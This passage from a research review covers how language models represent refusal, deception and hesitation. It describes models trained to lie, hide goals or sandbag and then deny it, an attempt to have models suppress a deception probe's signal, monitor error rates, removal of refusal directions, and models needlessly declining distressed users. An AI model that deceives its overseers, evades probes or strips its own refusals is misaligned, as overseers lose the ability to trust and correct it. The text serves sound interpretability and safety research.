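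Studies of activations offer at least as many places to look. Testing 32 layers at each of ten template tokens gives 320. If there is nothing to find and the researcher accepts results that chance would produce at most 5% of the time, about 16 places will still look meaningful. With 16 million autoencoder features, even a threshold of one in a thousand would let through about 16,000. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 320 tests and a 5% threshold, that means accepting only results that chance would produce at most once in 6,400 times.

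*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces the original mistake with a copy of BERT whose weights are random. Several of its activations correlated with whether a film review was positive, but a correction for multiple tests would rule these out. Probes raise a harder problem, because a random network still passes on traces of its input words, and those are enough to classify many reviews. The researchers used 1,000 sentences to train probes on every layer of the real BERT and of 100 random copies. The probes on the real model did much better than guessing at every layer, but they were not statistically distinguishable from the probes on the random copies at any layer.

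The test counts how many of the B random networks match or beat the real one:

p = (1 + number that match or beat it) / (B + 1)

Twenty random networks are enough to reach p = 0.048. If the real model fails this test, the researcher has no evidence that training added anything to what the words already supplied, though the model may still have the information.

Choosing the best layer is also a search. When Noël resampled the prompts in one published set-up, the best layer typically varied across 26% of the model, because many layers scored almost equally well. In a sound study, researchers choose the layer on one set of prompts and report its score on another. They can also repeat the entire search with the direction's labels scrambled. Noël did this for published scores on evaluation awareness, and the resulting meaningless directions scored between 70% and 116% of the published values.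 Across 11 combinations of models and concepts, including refusal, the real direction clearly beat its scrambled versions in only three. This comparison is somewhat harsh for refusal, since real and scrambled directions can both score so high that there is little room for a difference between them.

### Probes fail on new kinds of input

A probe that passes all these tests can still fail when the prompts change. The clearest evidence comes from deception research, where researchers have tested the same probes on several kinds of lying. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) first used a system prompt to tell models to lie. They then fine-tuned 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to keep secrets, for example to act on a belief that the user is a woman while denying knowing the user's gender. An existing probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest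 replies) fell from 0.85 on the prompted lies to 0.52 on the trained ones, where guessing would score 0.5. The balanced accuracy of a new probe, trained on the model's answer to "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

The older probe's AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. It still tended to rank lies above honest replies, but the cut-off that had worked on ordinary conversations was now in the wrong place. Reporting only the AUROC would hide this failure.

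One possible cause is that these probes learned to detect the instruction to lie. In a control experiment, *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) inserted replies that stated nothing, so none of them could be lies. "Lie" probes still separated prompts that told the model to deceive from prompts that did not. Similarly, a refusal probe trained on weapons requests could have learned to detect dangerous topics.

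More varied training data helps. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on 152,980 transcripts from 28 sources and tested them on AI agents that were secretly pursuing a second task. Performance kept improving as the training set grew to its full size. The probes were also tested on eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from the study by Cooney and colleagues, and the AUROC was above 0.90 for five. But comparing the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" when asked whether it had been truthful worked about as well on these eight. The best safeguard is to leave whole categories out of training, such as every medical request or every missing-file case, and report the results on them separately.

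### Feature labels mislead

Sparse autoencoders find features without labelled examples, but somebody still has to name the features, and the texts where a feature is strongest may show only part of what it responds to. Kazei used an autoencoder to break down the refusal direction in Qwen3-1.7B and found features for refusal openings, apologies, official language and hedging. One feature alone turned the first word of all 30 wrong answers tested into a refusal opening. "Formal opening" might describe that feature more accurately than the natural label, "refusal". *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites 2025 work by Heap and colleagues, who found features that looked meaningful in transformers with random weights.

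In the same year, two papers compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods, and the results disappointed many researchers. AxBench, by Wu and colleagues, found that the difference in means detected concepts better than autoencoder features did, and that prompting steered models better than any of the internal methods. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, compared probes built on autoencoder features with ordinary probes on more than a hundred datasets, under conditions where features might help, such as scarce or mislabelled data. Features did better on some datasets, but adding them to a researcher's set of methods did not consistently improve results.

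Defenders of autoencoders reply that these comparisons test the wrong skill. Peng, Movva and colleagues argued in a 2025 position paper that autoencoders are useful for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for, and that plain probes are better for concepts researchers can already name. This seems right for declining, since a researcher with a few hundred labelled requests has little reason to prefer an autoencoder as a detector. But an autoencoder can still add information. The four kinds of feature in Qwen's refusal direction showed that the direction was largely about tone, which a probe's accuracy would never have revealed.

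### Nobody can label the true state

All these remedies depend on correct labels. A researcher can run the model and see whether it declines, but this labels only the reply, not the state behind it. An assistant might answer despite a strong tendency to decline, or decline because one word triggered a habit. Reluctance may leave no sign in the reply.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that this is the main obstacle to progress on detecting deception. They focus on strategic deception, where a system tries to make somebody believe something false in order to achieve a goal. Testing a detector requires examples that are definitely strategic deception and examples that definitely aren't, and they think researchers have too few of either.

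One difficulty is telling whether a behavior is strategic or a reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice probably isn't trying to mislead her. Smith and colleagues point out that refusal is ambiguous in the same way, since models differ in whether they weigh up a request or respond to a simple trigger. These two processes could produce the same refusal but look quite different inside the model.

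Role-play also makes dishonesty harder to identify. One benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent who has covered up a security breach and must now answer the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described its own ramrod posture and professional mask, as a novelist would. When asked who wrote such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The benchmark counts the denial as dishonest, though the model may have been writing fiction and assumed that everyone would recognise it as fiction.

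A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. If Gemini then says "I am Qwen", it may be making an honest mistake. In the secret service scenario, by contrast, a request to stop role-playing almost always brought back the model's usual identity. A researcher who assumes that a model's belief under one prompt carries over to another will therefore mislabel some cases.

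Researchers have several ways around these problems, each of which tests for something easier to check than the state itself. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's default belief as the answer the ordinary assistant gives in all five samples when it has no reason to lie. It counts any statement that contradicts this belief as a lie, even in role-play. Hollinsworth and colleagues look for "knowing falsehoods", whether or not the model intends to deceive. They count a model as believing something if the conversation contains clear evidence for it, if the model says it once the pressure to deny it is removed, or if the model could not have done well in training without learning it.

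These definitions make it possible to test a probe on cases that no reader could tell apart from the text alone. Hollinsworth and colleagues took two models that both denied having the same hidden goal, although only one denial was true. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, yet a probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. This is good evidence that the probe was detecting something about the models.

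In harder cases, it is unclear how to label a model's denials. One model had been trained to do badly at maths on purpose and to deny it. The probe's AUROC on these denials was only 0.63, and Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the model may not have believed it had this habit. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the habit, which gives their argument some support. But if researchers can question the label whenever the probe disagrees with it, the test can no longer show that the probe is wrong. Another model had learned to promote a fictional cloud company to business customers only. The probe flagged 94% of its denials to business customers and 2% of the same denials to free users. The model may in some sense have had no such goal when talking to free users, so even a single model may need different labels in different conversations.

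Cooney and colleagues note that proving a model believes the opposite of what it says already requires a way to detect the lie, so the test cases can include only lies that are detectable somehow. They checked beliefs by reading the models' written reasoning, and then through tasks where the belief would matter indirectly, such as translating into French, which often marks the speaker's gender. In these tasks, their best models acted on the belief about the user's gender 78% of the time. Of their detectors, the one that read the reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. They attribute this partly to having selected the cases the same way.

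Despite these problems, studying such states is not hopeless. Smith and colleagues say that nobody can yet check whether a detector trained on simple cases works on serious ones, but they don't deny that it might. Declining is easier to study than deception because the behaviour is visible and researchers can produce it in many ways. For reluctance, researchers could borrow the approach of removing a pressure and count a model as reluctant if it complies under pressure but declines the same request without it. This definition would be workable, but some people would reasonably call the result "obedience under pressure" instead.

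### Models can change their own activations

Telling a model to think about a topic, or not to, changes how strongly its activations represent that topic, as it did for aquariums in Claude Opus 4.1. The same effect appears in 14 open-weight models from 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters, with no clear trend by size. Since even the smallest models show it, the cause is probably something simple, such as the instruction making certain tokens attract more attention, rather than the model monitoring its own states.

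A model might in principle hide a state from a probe without changing what it does. In one test, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B were instructed to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects and to conceal that they were doing so. Some prompts added that a researcher was reading the model's activations with a deception probe, along with an instruction to suppress the signal. With these prompts, the models still gave deliberately wrong answers in more than 90% of cases, and the probe detected this about as well as it did without the added text. The models could change how strongly they represented a word when asked to, but they could not evade the probe. The test covered only one probe and two models, neither of which had been trained to evade probes.

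In ordinary studies, readings are more likely to be distorted by accident than on purpose. Mentioning refusal in a prompt might raise a reading, so both groups of prompts should contain the same instructions.

### Rare states and false alarms

Suppose a probe has survived all of this. It catches 95% of the conversations in which a state is present, and it raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. If the state occurs in one conversation in 1,000, then among 100,000 conversations:

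- 100 contain the state, and the probe flags 95 of them.
- 99,900 do not, and the probe flags 999 of them.

The probe raises 1,094 alarms, of which 95 (about 9%) are correct. The AUROC and balanced accuracy don't reflect this, because neither depends on how common the state is.

Published error rates can also be too optimistic. One well-known deception probe reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive cases with a 1% false alarm rate. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the catch rate to 73.2%. If one case in 1,000 were deceptive, about 7% of such a probe's alarms would be correct, and it would miss more than a quarter of the deceptive cases.

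A long conversation is more likely to produce at least one false alarm if the probe takes many readings. If the false-alarm rate is 1% at each step and errors are independent, an agent that takes 50 innocent steps has about a 40% chance of setting off at least one alarm. Hollinsworth and colleagues, who score agents step by step, note that false positives may be a challenge in real use.

A second check can help a lot if it makes different mistakes. If two independent probes with these error rates both had to agree before raising an alarm, about 90% of the alarms would be correct. But two probes on the same activations will tend to make mistakes on the same conversations, so the second check should use other evidence, such as a person's judgment of the transcript.

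A researcher may only want to know how common the state is, in which case individual errors matter less. The researcher can subtract the expected false alarms from the total and correct for missed cases. This works only if the false-alarm rate is known very precisely. In the example, if the false-alarm rate were actually 1.1% instead of 1%, the estimate would be about two conversations in 1,000, twice the real figure.

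The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half the alarms to be right, and to about 0.01% for nine in ten to be right. Confirming a rate of 0.01% would take roughly 30,000 conversations known to be free of the state, with no false alarms.

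## How models represent declining a request

The idea that models have a refusal direction became prominent in June 2024, when Arditi and colleagues reported finding one in each of 13 open-weight chat models. The models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and had between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers computed the difference between the mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at every layer and template token, then kept the direction that did best on other prompts. In Llama 3 8B, the chosen direction came from the fifth token from the end, at layer 12 of 32.

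Adding the direction made models decline harmless requests. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B normally lists them, but with the direction added it replied that the topic was inappropriate. Suppressing the direction makes models refuse harmful requests much less often, so the models evidently use it.

These results leave open what the direction represents. The models declined most of the harmful instructions and answered most of the harmless ones, so the comparison can't separate "this is harmful" from "I will decline". The researchers also chose among candidate directions partly by how each one changed the probability of typical refusal words, such as "I", at the start of the reply, which favours directions that affect the opening words. Kainan and Zychlinski (2025) discuss this measure in *Do Stop Me Now*. Arditi and colleagues cautioned that the direction's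 name describes what it does, and that it might represent harm or danger instead.

### More than one direction

Subtracting one average from another gives only one direction, so this method could not have revealed a second at the same layer and token. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for others by numerical optimisation. They required that adding more of a direction make refusal steadily more likely, and that removing it affect refusals but not replies to harmless requests.

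They found whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone contains every direction of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0

Here b₁ to bₙ are directions at right angles to each other. With n = 2, the cone is the quarter of a plane between the two directions, and every direction in that quarter affects refusal. The weights cannot be negative because a negative weight would work against refusal.

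Wollschläger and colleagues tested each cone by drawing 256 directions from it at random. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. As the number of dimensions rose, more of the sampled directions had little effect, and in Gemma 2 2B there was no benefit from going beyond four dimensions. Larger Qwen models supported higher-dimensional cones than smaller ones, plausibly because they have larger activations, with 5,120 numbers in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

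Perpendicular directions can still depend on each other. Removing one leaves the projection onto the other unchanged at that layer, but the next layer computes from the whole activation. If that layer's output along the second direction depends on the first, removing the first can weaken the second in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing either the difference-in-means direction or a refusal direction perpendicular to it weakened the other in later layers.

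They therefore proposed a stricter criterion. Two directions are representationally independent if removing either one leaves the activation's cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions approximately met this criterion. Each affected refusal more than a random direction did, and in Gemma 2 2B their effects added up, which suggests that they act on different parts of the computation.

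This is good evidence against a single refusal direction, but it doesn't show that a model uses all these directions when it declines an ordinary request, because optimisation searches for any direction that can produce a refusal. Every run also used the same target replies, which the researchers had generated using the original difference-in-means direction. They acknowledge that this may have limited how distinct the mechanisms they found were.

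### Judging a request harmful and declining it

When a model declines a harmful request, it may have computed both that the request is harmful and that it will not comply. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used models' mistakes, in which they answered harmful requests or declined harmless ones, to distinguish the two. The researchers located the centre of the activations for harmful requests that a model declined, and the centre for harmless requests that it answered. Then they checked which centre the activations for the mistakes were closer to.

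At the last token of the user's instruction, the model's activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, so a harmful request that the model went on to answer was still close to the other harmful ones. At the last token of the chat template, just before the reply, activations grouped by whether the model was about to refuse or answer, and the same request was close to the harmless requests that the model answered.

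The grouping at the later token is some of the best evidence that a refusal reading reflects more than harmful vocabulary, because in these cases the model's behaviour doesn't match the harmfulness of the request. It isn't conclusive, since something in the wording presumably triggers each mistake, and a probe could detect that too.

Subtracting a model's activations on harmless requests from its activations on harmful ones, measured at the end of the instruction, gives a harmfulness direction. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1. But adding either direction makes a model decline harmless requests, so measuring refusal rates alone is not enough to show that the two directions have different functions.

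Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a test in which recognising harm and producing words of refusal lead to opposite answers. The prompt states what a user wants to do, asks whether this could cause harm, and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it could not. They report the following pattern:

| Change to activations | User wants to make a cake | User wants to make a bomb |
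|---|---|---|
| None | No | Certainly |
| Harmfulness direction added (cake) or subtracted (bomb) | Certainly | No |
| Refusal direction added | No | No |

Changing the harmfulness direction reverses the model's answer about harm. The refusal direction leaves the answer for the cake as "No", which is weak evidence because a direction with no effect would do the same. The bomb example is more informative because adding the refusal direction changes a correct "Certainly" to a wrong "No", as one would expect if the direction promotes negative words regardless of their meaning in context.

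A reader of the researchers' online summary, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, objected that saying "No" to a question is not declining to answer it. If the refusal direction mostly produces "No", the reader argued, perhaps it does not control refusal. The researchers replied that the name describes the direction's function, and that the direction may have only the shallow effect of bringing out refusal words. They added that without the instruction to answer "Certainly" or "No", the direction sometimes makes the model ignore the question and decline, and sometimes still produces something like "No". They left open whether models represent the general idea of declining or only the words that usually express it.

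The harmfulness reading could help catch dangerous requests that a model fails to decline. On harmful requests presented with persuasive arguments, a detector based on Qwen2's own activations was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model that Meta trained to detect unsafe content. The reading also changed little when researchers fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions. However, in *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes for harmful input were more than 98% accurate on prompts like those in their training data, but their accuracy fell by between 15 and 99 percentage points on other datasets. Both results could be right, because a model may represent harmfulness even if a probe trained on a narrow set of prompts learns their phrasing instead.

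"Harmfulness" may also be too broad a name. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more between kinds of risk than refusal directions do. In the main experiments of *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, Bryan Maruyama and Daniele Pace tracked subcategories of harm through the training of an openly documented model. The subcategories never converged on one direction, but they occupied a shared, structured region.

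These representations seem to form partly during pre-training and then strengthen in post-training. In the project, directions taken from late in pre-training had a modest effect on the finished assistant, and directions from after post-training steered it much more effectively. This fits with 2024 work by Kissane and colleagues, who found that base models already refuse a good deal and that refusal directions from assistants also work in base models.

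### Declining for other reasons

All these studies concern safety, but a model should also represent declining when it lacks a file or an ability, or when a question has no determinate answer.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 sets of prompts on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and an older 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Six sets concerned safety, policy or professional advice. Two involved abilities or human attributes the model lacks, two contained prompts that were incomplete or impossible to settle, and one contained harmless requests that models often refuse by mistake. For each set, the researchers computed a difference-in-means direction against harmless prompts.

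In Gemma, most pairs of directions had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, and some were close to perpendicular. The safety and policy directions formed one cluster, while those for missing ability and missing information formed another. The researchers then steered each model with each direction and gave it 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model declined half of each set. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts declined, then the percentage of harmless ones, for six of the 11 directions.

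| Source of direction | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B | Typical style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 100 / 100 | 99 / 100 | 94 / 97 | Cites safety, illegality or harm |
| Professional advice | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 97 / 100 | Moral judgement or professional disclaimer |
| Human attributes | 100 / 97 | 88 / 85 | 96 / 100 | Stresses that the model is not human |
| Missing ability | 98 / 97 | 92 / 90 | 97 / 100 | Stresses impossibility or lack of agency |
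| Unanswerable question | 96 / 93 | 97 / 93 | 97 / 90 | Stresses impossibility or lack of agency |
| Incomplete request | 92 / 94 | 65 / 70 | 50 / 47 | Short expression of confusion |

The choice of direction affected how the models declined more than how often they did. Joad and colleagues compare the directions to a single control knob because each one raised refusal of harmless and harmful prompts together. This fits most of the results, but the direction for incomplete requests is a clear exception, with little effect on refusal in Llama and none overall in Qwen. Many of the other refusal rates are near 100%, which would make differences hard to see, although the researchers report a similar trade-off at lower strengths.

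Different directions can have the same effect on the refusal rate if they share a component. Suppose the safety direction is (0.7, 0.7, 0) and the missing-ability direction is (0.7, 0, 0.7), which gives them a cosine similarity of 0.5. If the model declines whenever the first entry is high enough, adding ten times either direction has the same effect, because both raise that entry by 7. The other two entries could determine whether the reply mentions danger or a missing ability.

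Joad and colleagues found support for this account using sparse autoencoders. A small core of features was active in many kinds of refusal, while a larger set was specific to particular styles or subjects, such as legal disclaimers. Steering with ten refusal features at once again acted as a single control on refusal, while random features had much weaker effects. Several core features were labeled as being about harm on one dataset and about missing abilities on another. These features might represent something more general, such as declining, that the labels describe too narrowly.

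The cosine similarities are weaker evidence for a shared component than they seem. Ten of the 11 directions came from subtracting the same pool of harmless prompts, which gives them something in common however different the reasons for declining. Let a, b and c be the average activations for weapons requests, missing-file requests and harmless requests, and suppose these are perpendicular and equally long. Then

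cos(a − c, b − c) = |c|² / (√2|c| × √2|c|) = 0.5

This is in the middle of the range that Joad and colleagues report, even though a and b have nothing in common. The directions might therefore share only a move away from ordinary answerable requests. That would still be relevant to declining, but it is a vaguer property.

More direct evidence comes from suppressing the safety direction. This largely stopped safety refusals, but models still declined 30% to 50% of prompts that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities, so these kinds of declining must depend partly on something other than that direction.

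The shared component might also be only a common opening. Kainan and Zychlinski recorded the probabilities that models assigned to every possible first word of a reply. On a map of these probabilities, the ordinary chats closest to the safety refusals were mostly ones with missing context, such as a request to translate "the sentence below" when there was no sentence. A request for a Black Forest cake recipe also moved towards the refusals when the system prompt forbade the recipe. The map can distort distances because it compresses many thousands of dimensions into two, but the result makes sense because models open many kinds of refusal with the same few words. Any measurement taken close to the reply will therefore tend to make these refusals look alike.

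### How refusal depends on persona

Marks and colleagues argue that post-training teaches a model to play a character called the Assistant. If so, refusal may be one of that character's habits. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, tested whether making the character more compliant changes refusal. They derived a direction for a compliant persona in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and measured how each model responded to 313 harmful prompts.

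Steering towards the compliant persona reduced Llama's refusal rate from 97.4% to 1.6%, and Qwen's from 69.0% to 31.9%. The persona direction was only weakly opposed to the refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, so it was not simply the refusal direction reversed. The fall in refusals overstates the change in willingness to comply. In Llama, only 42% of the steered replies complied, while 56% were degenerate, meaning incoherent or only partly responsive.

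Zhong and Li argue that the persona acts on refusal late, after the model has computed that it should decline. When they removed the persona direction from Llama's activations at layer 20, refusal returned to 96.8%. But they had also added the direction at layer 20, so removing it there mostly undid their own intervention. The result shows that refusal doesn't need the persona component, but it doesn't show where the persona has its effect.

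Removing the direction two layers after adding it brought refusal back to 85.9%, while removing a random direction there left it at 1.6%. Removing the direction four layers after adding it restored only 49.8%. Much of the effect therefore occurs within a few layers of the steering. This is consistent with a late gate on refusal, but the effect might move if the steering were applied at a different layer.

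Zhong and Li's other argument is based on adding the refusal direction during persona steering. Adding it at an early layer left Llama's refusal rate at 2.6%, while adding it at one late layer raised the rate to 42.8%. They conclude that the persona prevents a refusal signal from reaching the output. But late layers are closer to the choice of the next word, so adding the direction there might just have produced the opening of a refusal. They claim only that the direction influences refusal, without fully explaining the mechanism, and note that larger, reasoning and mixture-of-experts models may behave differently.

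Despite these reservations, the study is a reason to keep the system prompt and persona fixed when comparing refusal readings, because whether a model refuses a request can depend on the character it is playing.

### When the user is in distress

People who tell an assistant about suicidal thoughts are usually expressing distress and not asking for help with anything harmful, but some models decline to engage. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (*Risk and Refusal*, 2026) used these cases to test whether the refusal direction works beyond harmful requests. They built the direction from general harmful and harmless instructions, excluding anything related to suicide or self-harm, and then applied it to social media posts from three datasets.

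The direction predicted which disclosures a model would decline to engage with, with an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.90 in Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, and between 0.88 and 0.93 in Llama 3.1 8B. The people who wrote these posts were not necessarily asking for harmful instructions, so the direction detects something broader than harmful requests, unless the models misclassify the posts as such requests. Goel and colleagues do not claim to have settled this question.

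They also removed the direction and tested each model on sets of posts that included every disclosure it had declined. In Llama, refusals of all kinds fell from between 30% and 39% of replies to below 1%. In Phi, explicit refusals fell from between 20% and 31% to below 1%, but the model still avoided engaging in other ways. Referrals, disclaimers or generic remarks in place of a real response made up 15.6% of its replies to the Reddit posts before the removal and 18.1% afterwards. The direction therefore seems to control most ways of declining in Llama, but mainly the explicit wording in Phi.

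Removing the direction reduced refusals but increased the share of replies to Reddit posts in which an AI judge found at least one safety problem, from 44.7% to 71.4% in Phi and from 48.2% to 71.9% in Llama. The models also named the risk of suicide less often. This may be because the direction represents some recognition of danger as well as a tendency to decline, which is plausible given that it was derived from harmful and harmless prompts.

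Instructions written with clinicians' help worked much better. With these instructions and labels describing the posts' content, Phi declined to engage with 1.7% of the Reddit posts in this set, compared with 35.3% without them, and the judge found problems in only 2.9% of its replies. The instructions also lowered the projection onto the refusal direction. When the researchers reversed this shift while keeping the instructions, Phi's refusals rose to 10.5%, but the judge still found problems in only 3.7% of replies. In Phi, the shift therefore accounted for part of the drop in refusals but very little of the improvement in quality. In Llama, reversing the shift did not bring refusals back at all.

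### Predicting a refusal before the first word

An internal state of declining should be detectable before the reply starts, at least when the model's behaviour is predictable. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained linear probes on the last token of the prompt, mostly in Llama 3.1 8B, to predict what the model would eventually do. Each probe made a prediction only when its confidence passed a threshold, which they set so that at least 90% of these predictions were right on a separate set of prompts.

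For 83% of requests in a mixture of malicious and benign ones, the probe made a confident prediction of whether the model would refuse, and more than 90% of these predictions were correct. It was confident far less often on two sets of questions that included unanswerable ones (44% and 15%). Part of this difference may be because the researchers had told the model to refuse malicious requests, so a probe could predict refusal by recognising malice.

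A probe's accuracy also depends on where in the prompt it is applied. In a test on multiple-choice questions about short stories, probes on the first quarter of the question predicted the model's answer little better than chance. Accuracy then rose gradually and jumped at the last few tokens. The analysis did not cover refusals, but the result suggests that information about the coming reply becomes easy to read only near the end of the prompt.

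Predicting a refusal may not require activations. Kainan and Zychlinski used only the probabilities for the first word of the reply to sort about 3,000 chats into refusals, greetings, thanks and everything else. For refusals, the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted refusals that were correct with the share of actual refusals caught, was between 0.987 and 0.999 in seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The harmful requests in this dataset were mostly blatant, so borderline requests would probably be harder to classify. Still, any probe on activations near the reply should have to beat this baseline, because otherwise it could just be detecting the first word.

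Prediction becomes harder when a model writes out its reasoning first. Kainan and Zychlinski had to give their two reasoning models an empty reasoning section before this method would work. Otherwise, the opening word starts the reasoning and is a poor guide to the outcome. *First Token Matters* (2026) found that, in the model it examined, openings such as "Okay" and "Alright" rose towards the top of the predictions in the deep layers whether the final reply was harmful or safe.

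Some prompts do not determine whether a model will refuse. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) examines prompts that a model sometimes refuses and sometimes complies with, depending on the reasoning it writes. The experiment cuts the reasoning off after each sentence, has the model complete it ten times from that point, and scores the replies to find the sentences at which a refusal becomes likely or unlikely. Replies that follow the same complete reasoning nearly always agree, but the reasoning varies between runs, so even a perfect probe on the prompt could give only the probability of a refusal.

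A refusal score can also stay high for most of the reasoning and then drop. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) applied a refusal probe to each token of the reasoning. In models that did badly on safety tests, the score was about as high as in safer models until the last few tokens before the reply, where it dropped sharply. Safer models, such as Phi and the reasoning version of Qwen3, had little or no drop. A probe applied only in the middle of the reasoning would have predicted refusals that did not happen. The probe may have detected a tendency to decline that later weakened, or a judgement that the request was harmful, which need not have changed.

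### A decision, a judgement or a stock phrase

Researchers can clearly decode something related to refusal, and models clearly use it. There is also fairly good evidence that it reflects more than the text, mainly because when models refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones, their activations before the reply group by behaviour rather than by harmfulness. Most of the remaining doubt is about whether "refusal" is the right name for it.

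The reading at the end of the user's instruction is well described as a judgement that the request is harmful. This reading follows harmfulness even when the model's behaviour does not, and changing it reverses the model's answers about harm. The same description fits the reading just before the reply poorly, and it cannot explain why models decline when information is missing.

Interpreting that later reading as "preparation of a stock phrase" explains the wrong "No" in the bomb test, the similar first words of different refusals, and the results in Phi, where removing the direction ended explicit refusals but not evasive replies. It also fits Kazei's experiments with small models, in which steering produced the opening words of a refusal more reliably than the refusal itself.

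But a single stock phrase cannot account for everything. Steering with different directions made models decline in quite different words, from expressions of confusion to moral judgements. In Llama, removing the refusal direction reduced evasive replies as well as explicit refusals. These results suggest a more general tendency to decline in at least some models, although each style might also have its own stock phrase. (Styles may differ in other ways too, since Sofroniew and colleagues found anger-related activity during some of Claude's refusals.)

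These models probably represent whether a request is harmful and, closer to the reply, a readiness to produce refusal language. It is uncertain whether they also have a state of declining that is separate from both. Nearly all the causal evidence comes from models with fewer than 15 billion parameters that answer without reasoning first, apart from the larger models in the 2024 study.

An extension of the test by Zhao and colleagues could help to settle whether the refusal direction represents declining or only stock phrases of refusal. A researcher could tell a model to reply only "blue" if it will do a task and "green" if it will not, and swap the meanings in half the prompts. The requests would include dangerous tasks, impossible tasks and tasks that need missing files. If adding the direction made the model more likely to choose whichever colour meant declining, stock phrases could not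 explain the result. If it favoured neither colour, or the same colour under both meanings, calling it a "refusal direction" would overstate what it represents.

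## How models represent hesitation

"Hesitation" in a language model can refer to at least three conditions. The first is uncertainty, where the model lacks the information to settle on an answer, as when a user asks where an obscure basketball player was born. The second is reluctance, where the model has an answer but is less likely to give it, perhaps because the user has mentioned wanting to hurt someone. The third is conflict, where two processes in the model favour different responses, such as a memorised answer and a calculated one.

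Each condition leads to different predictions:

| | Activations | Output probabilities | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | The fact is missing, or the model represents that it is missing | Spread over several answers | Hedges, guesses, admissions of ignorance |
| Reluctance | The answer is present, along with something that suppresses it | The answer is less likely than it would be without the reason to withhold it | Disclaimers, alternatives, partial answers |
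| Conflict | Separate processes each promote a response | Two responses are both likely, or the lead changes between tokens | Corrections, switching back and forth |

Output probabilities alone can't distinguish uncertainty from a conflict between internal processes. Suppose a model gives 50% to the answer 24 and 50% to the answer 48. It may have no information favouring either answer, or one process may promote 24 while another promotes 48. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to look inside the model, for example by suppressing whatever promotes 48 and checking whether 24 becomes the dominant answer.

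### Why wording is weak evidence

Models that reason in writing often produce "Wait" or "I'm not sure". These phrases may reflect uncertainty, but they can also appear for other reasons. People often write them, so a model can learn where they usually appear. Training that rewards correct final answers can also reinforce a habit of double-checking, whether or not anything is wrong. Finally, a "Wait" with a probability of only 10% will appear by chance in about one run in ten.

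Hedging can also come from training on a particular character. Claude Mythos Preview often hedges when users ask about its experiences, with phrases such as "I genuinely don't know what I am". In the model's system card (a developer's published report on testing), Anthropic describes using a method that estimates which training examples contributed to these phrases. These were often examples about Claude's character, specifically about uncertainty over whether models are conscious. Anthropic thinks some hedging on this topic is appropriate, but calls the current amount excessive and sometimes "overly performative".

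Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, compared the written reasoning of seven models with their final replies. In 3% to 12% of cases, depending on the model and dataset, only one of the two was harmful. A probe reading at a single token is not a reliable substitute for the text, because readings of harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next. Probes that combined activations from many tokens predicted harmful replies with an average AUROC of about 0.92, compared with 0.72 for probes on the last token. These results do not concern "Wait" itself, but they suggest that a researcher should not conclude much from a spike at that one word.

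### Known and unknown names

The best evidence on uncertainty concerns names. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked two Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders to look for features that respond to one group and not the other at the last token of the name:

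score = share of unknown names where the feature is active − share of known names where it is active

To find features that applied across all four types of name, the researchers ranked each feature by its lowest score among the four. The best "unknown" feature was active on "Wilson Brown" (a made-up player) and "20 Angry Men", while a matching "known" feature was active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men". Unknown features were also active more often on the titles of songs released after the models' training data ended.

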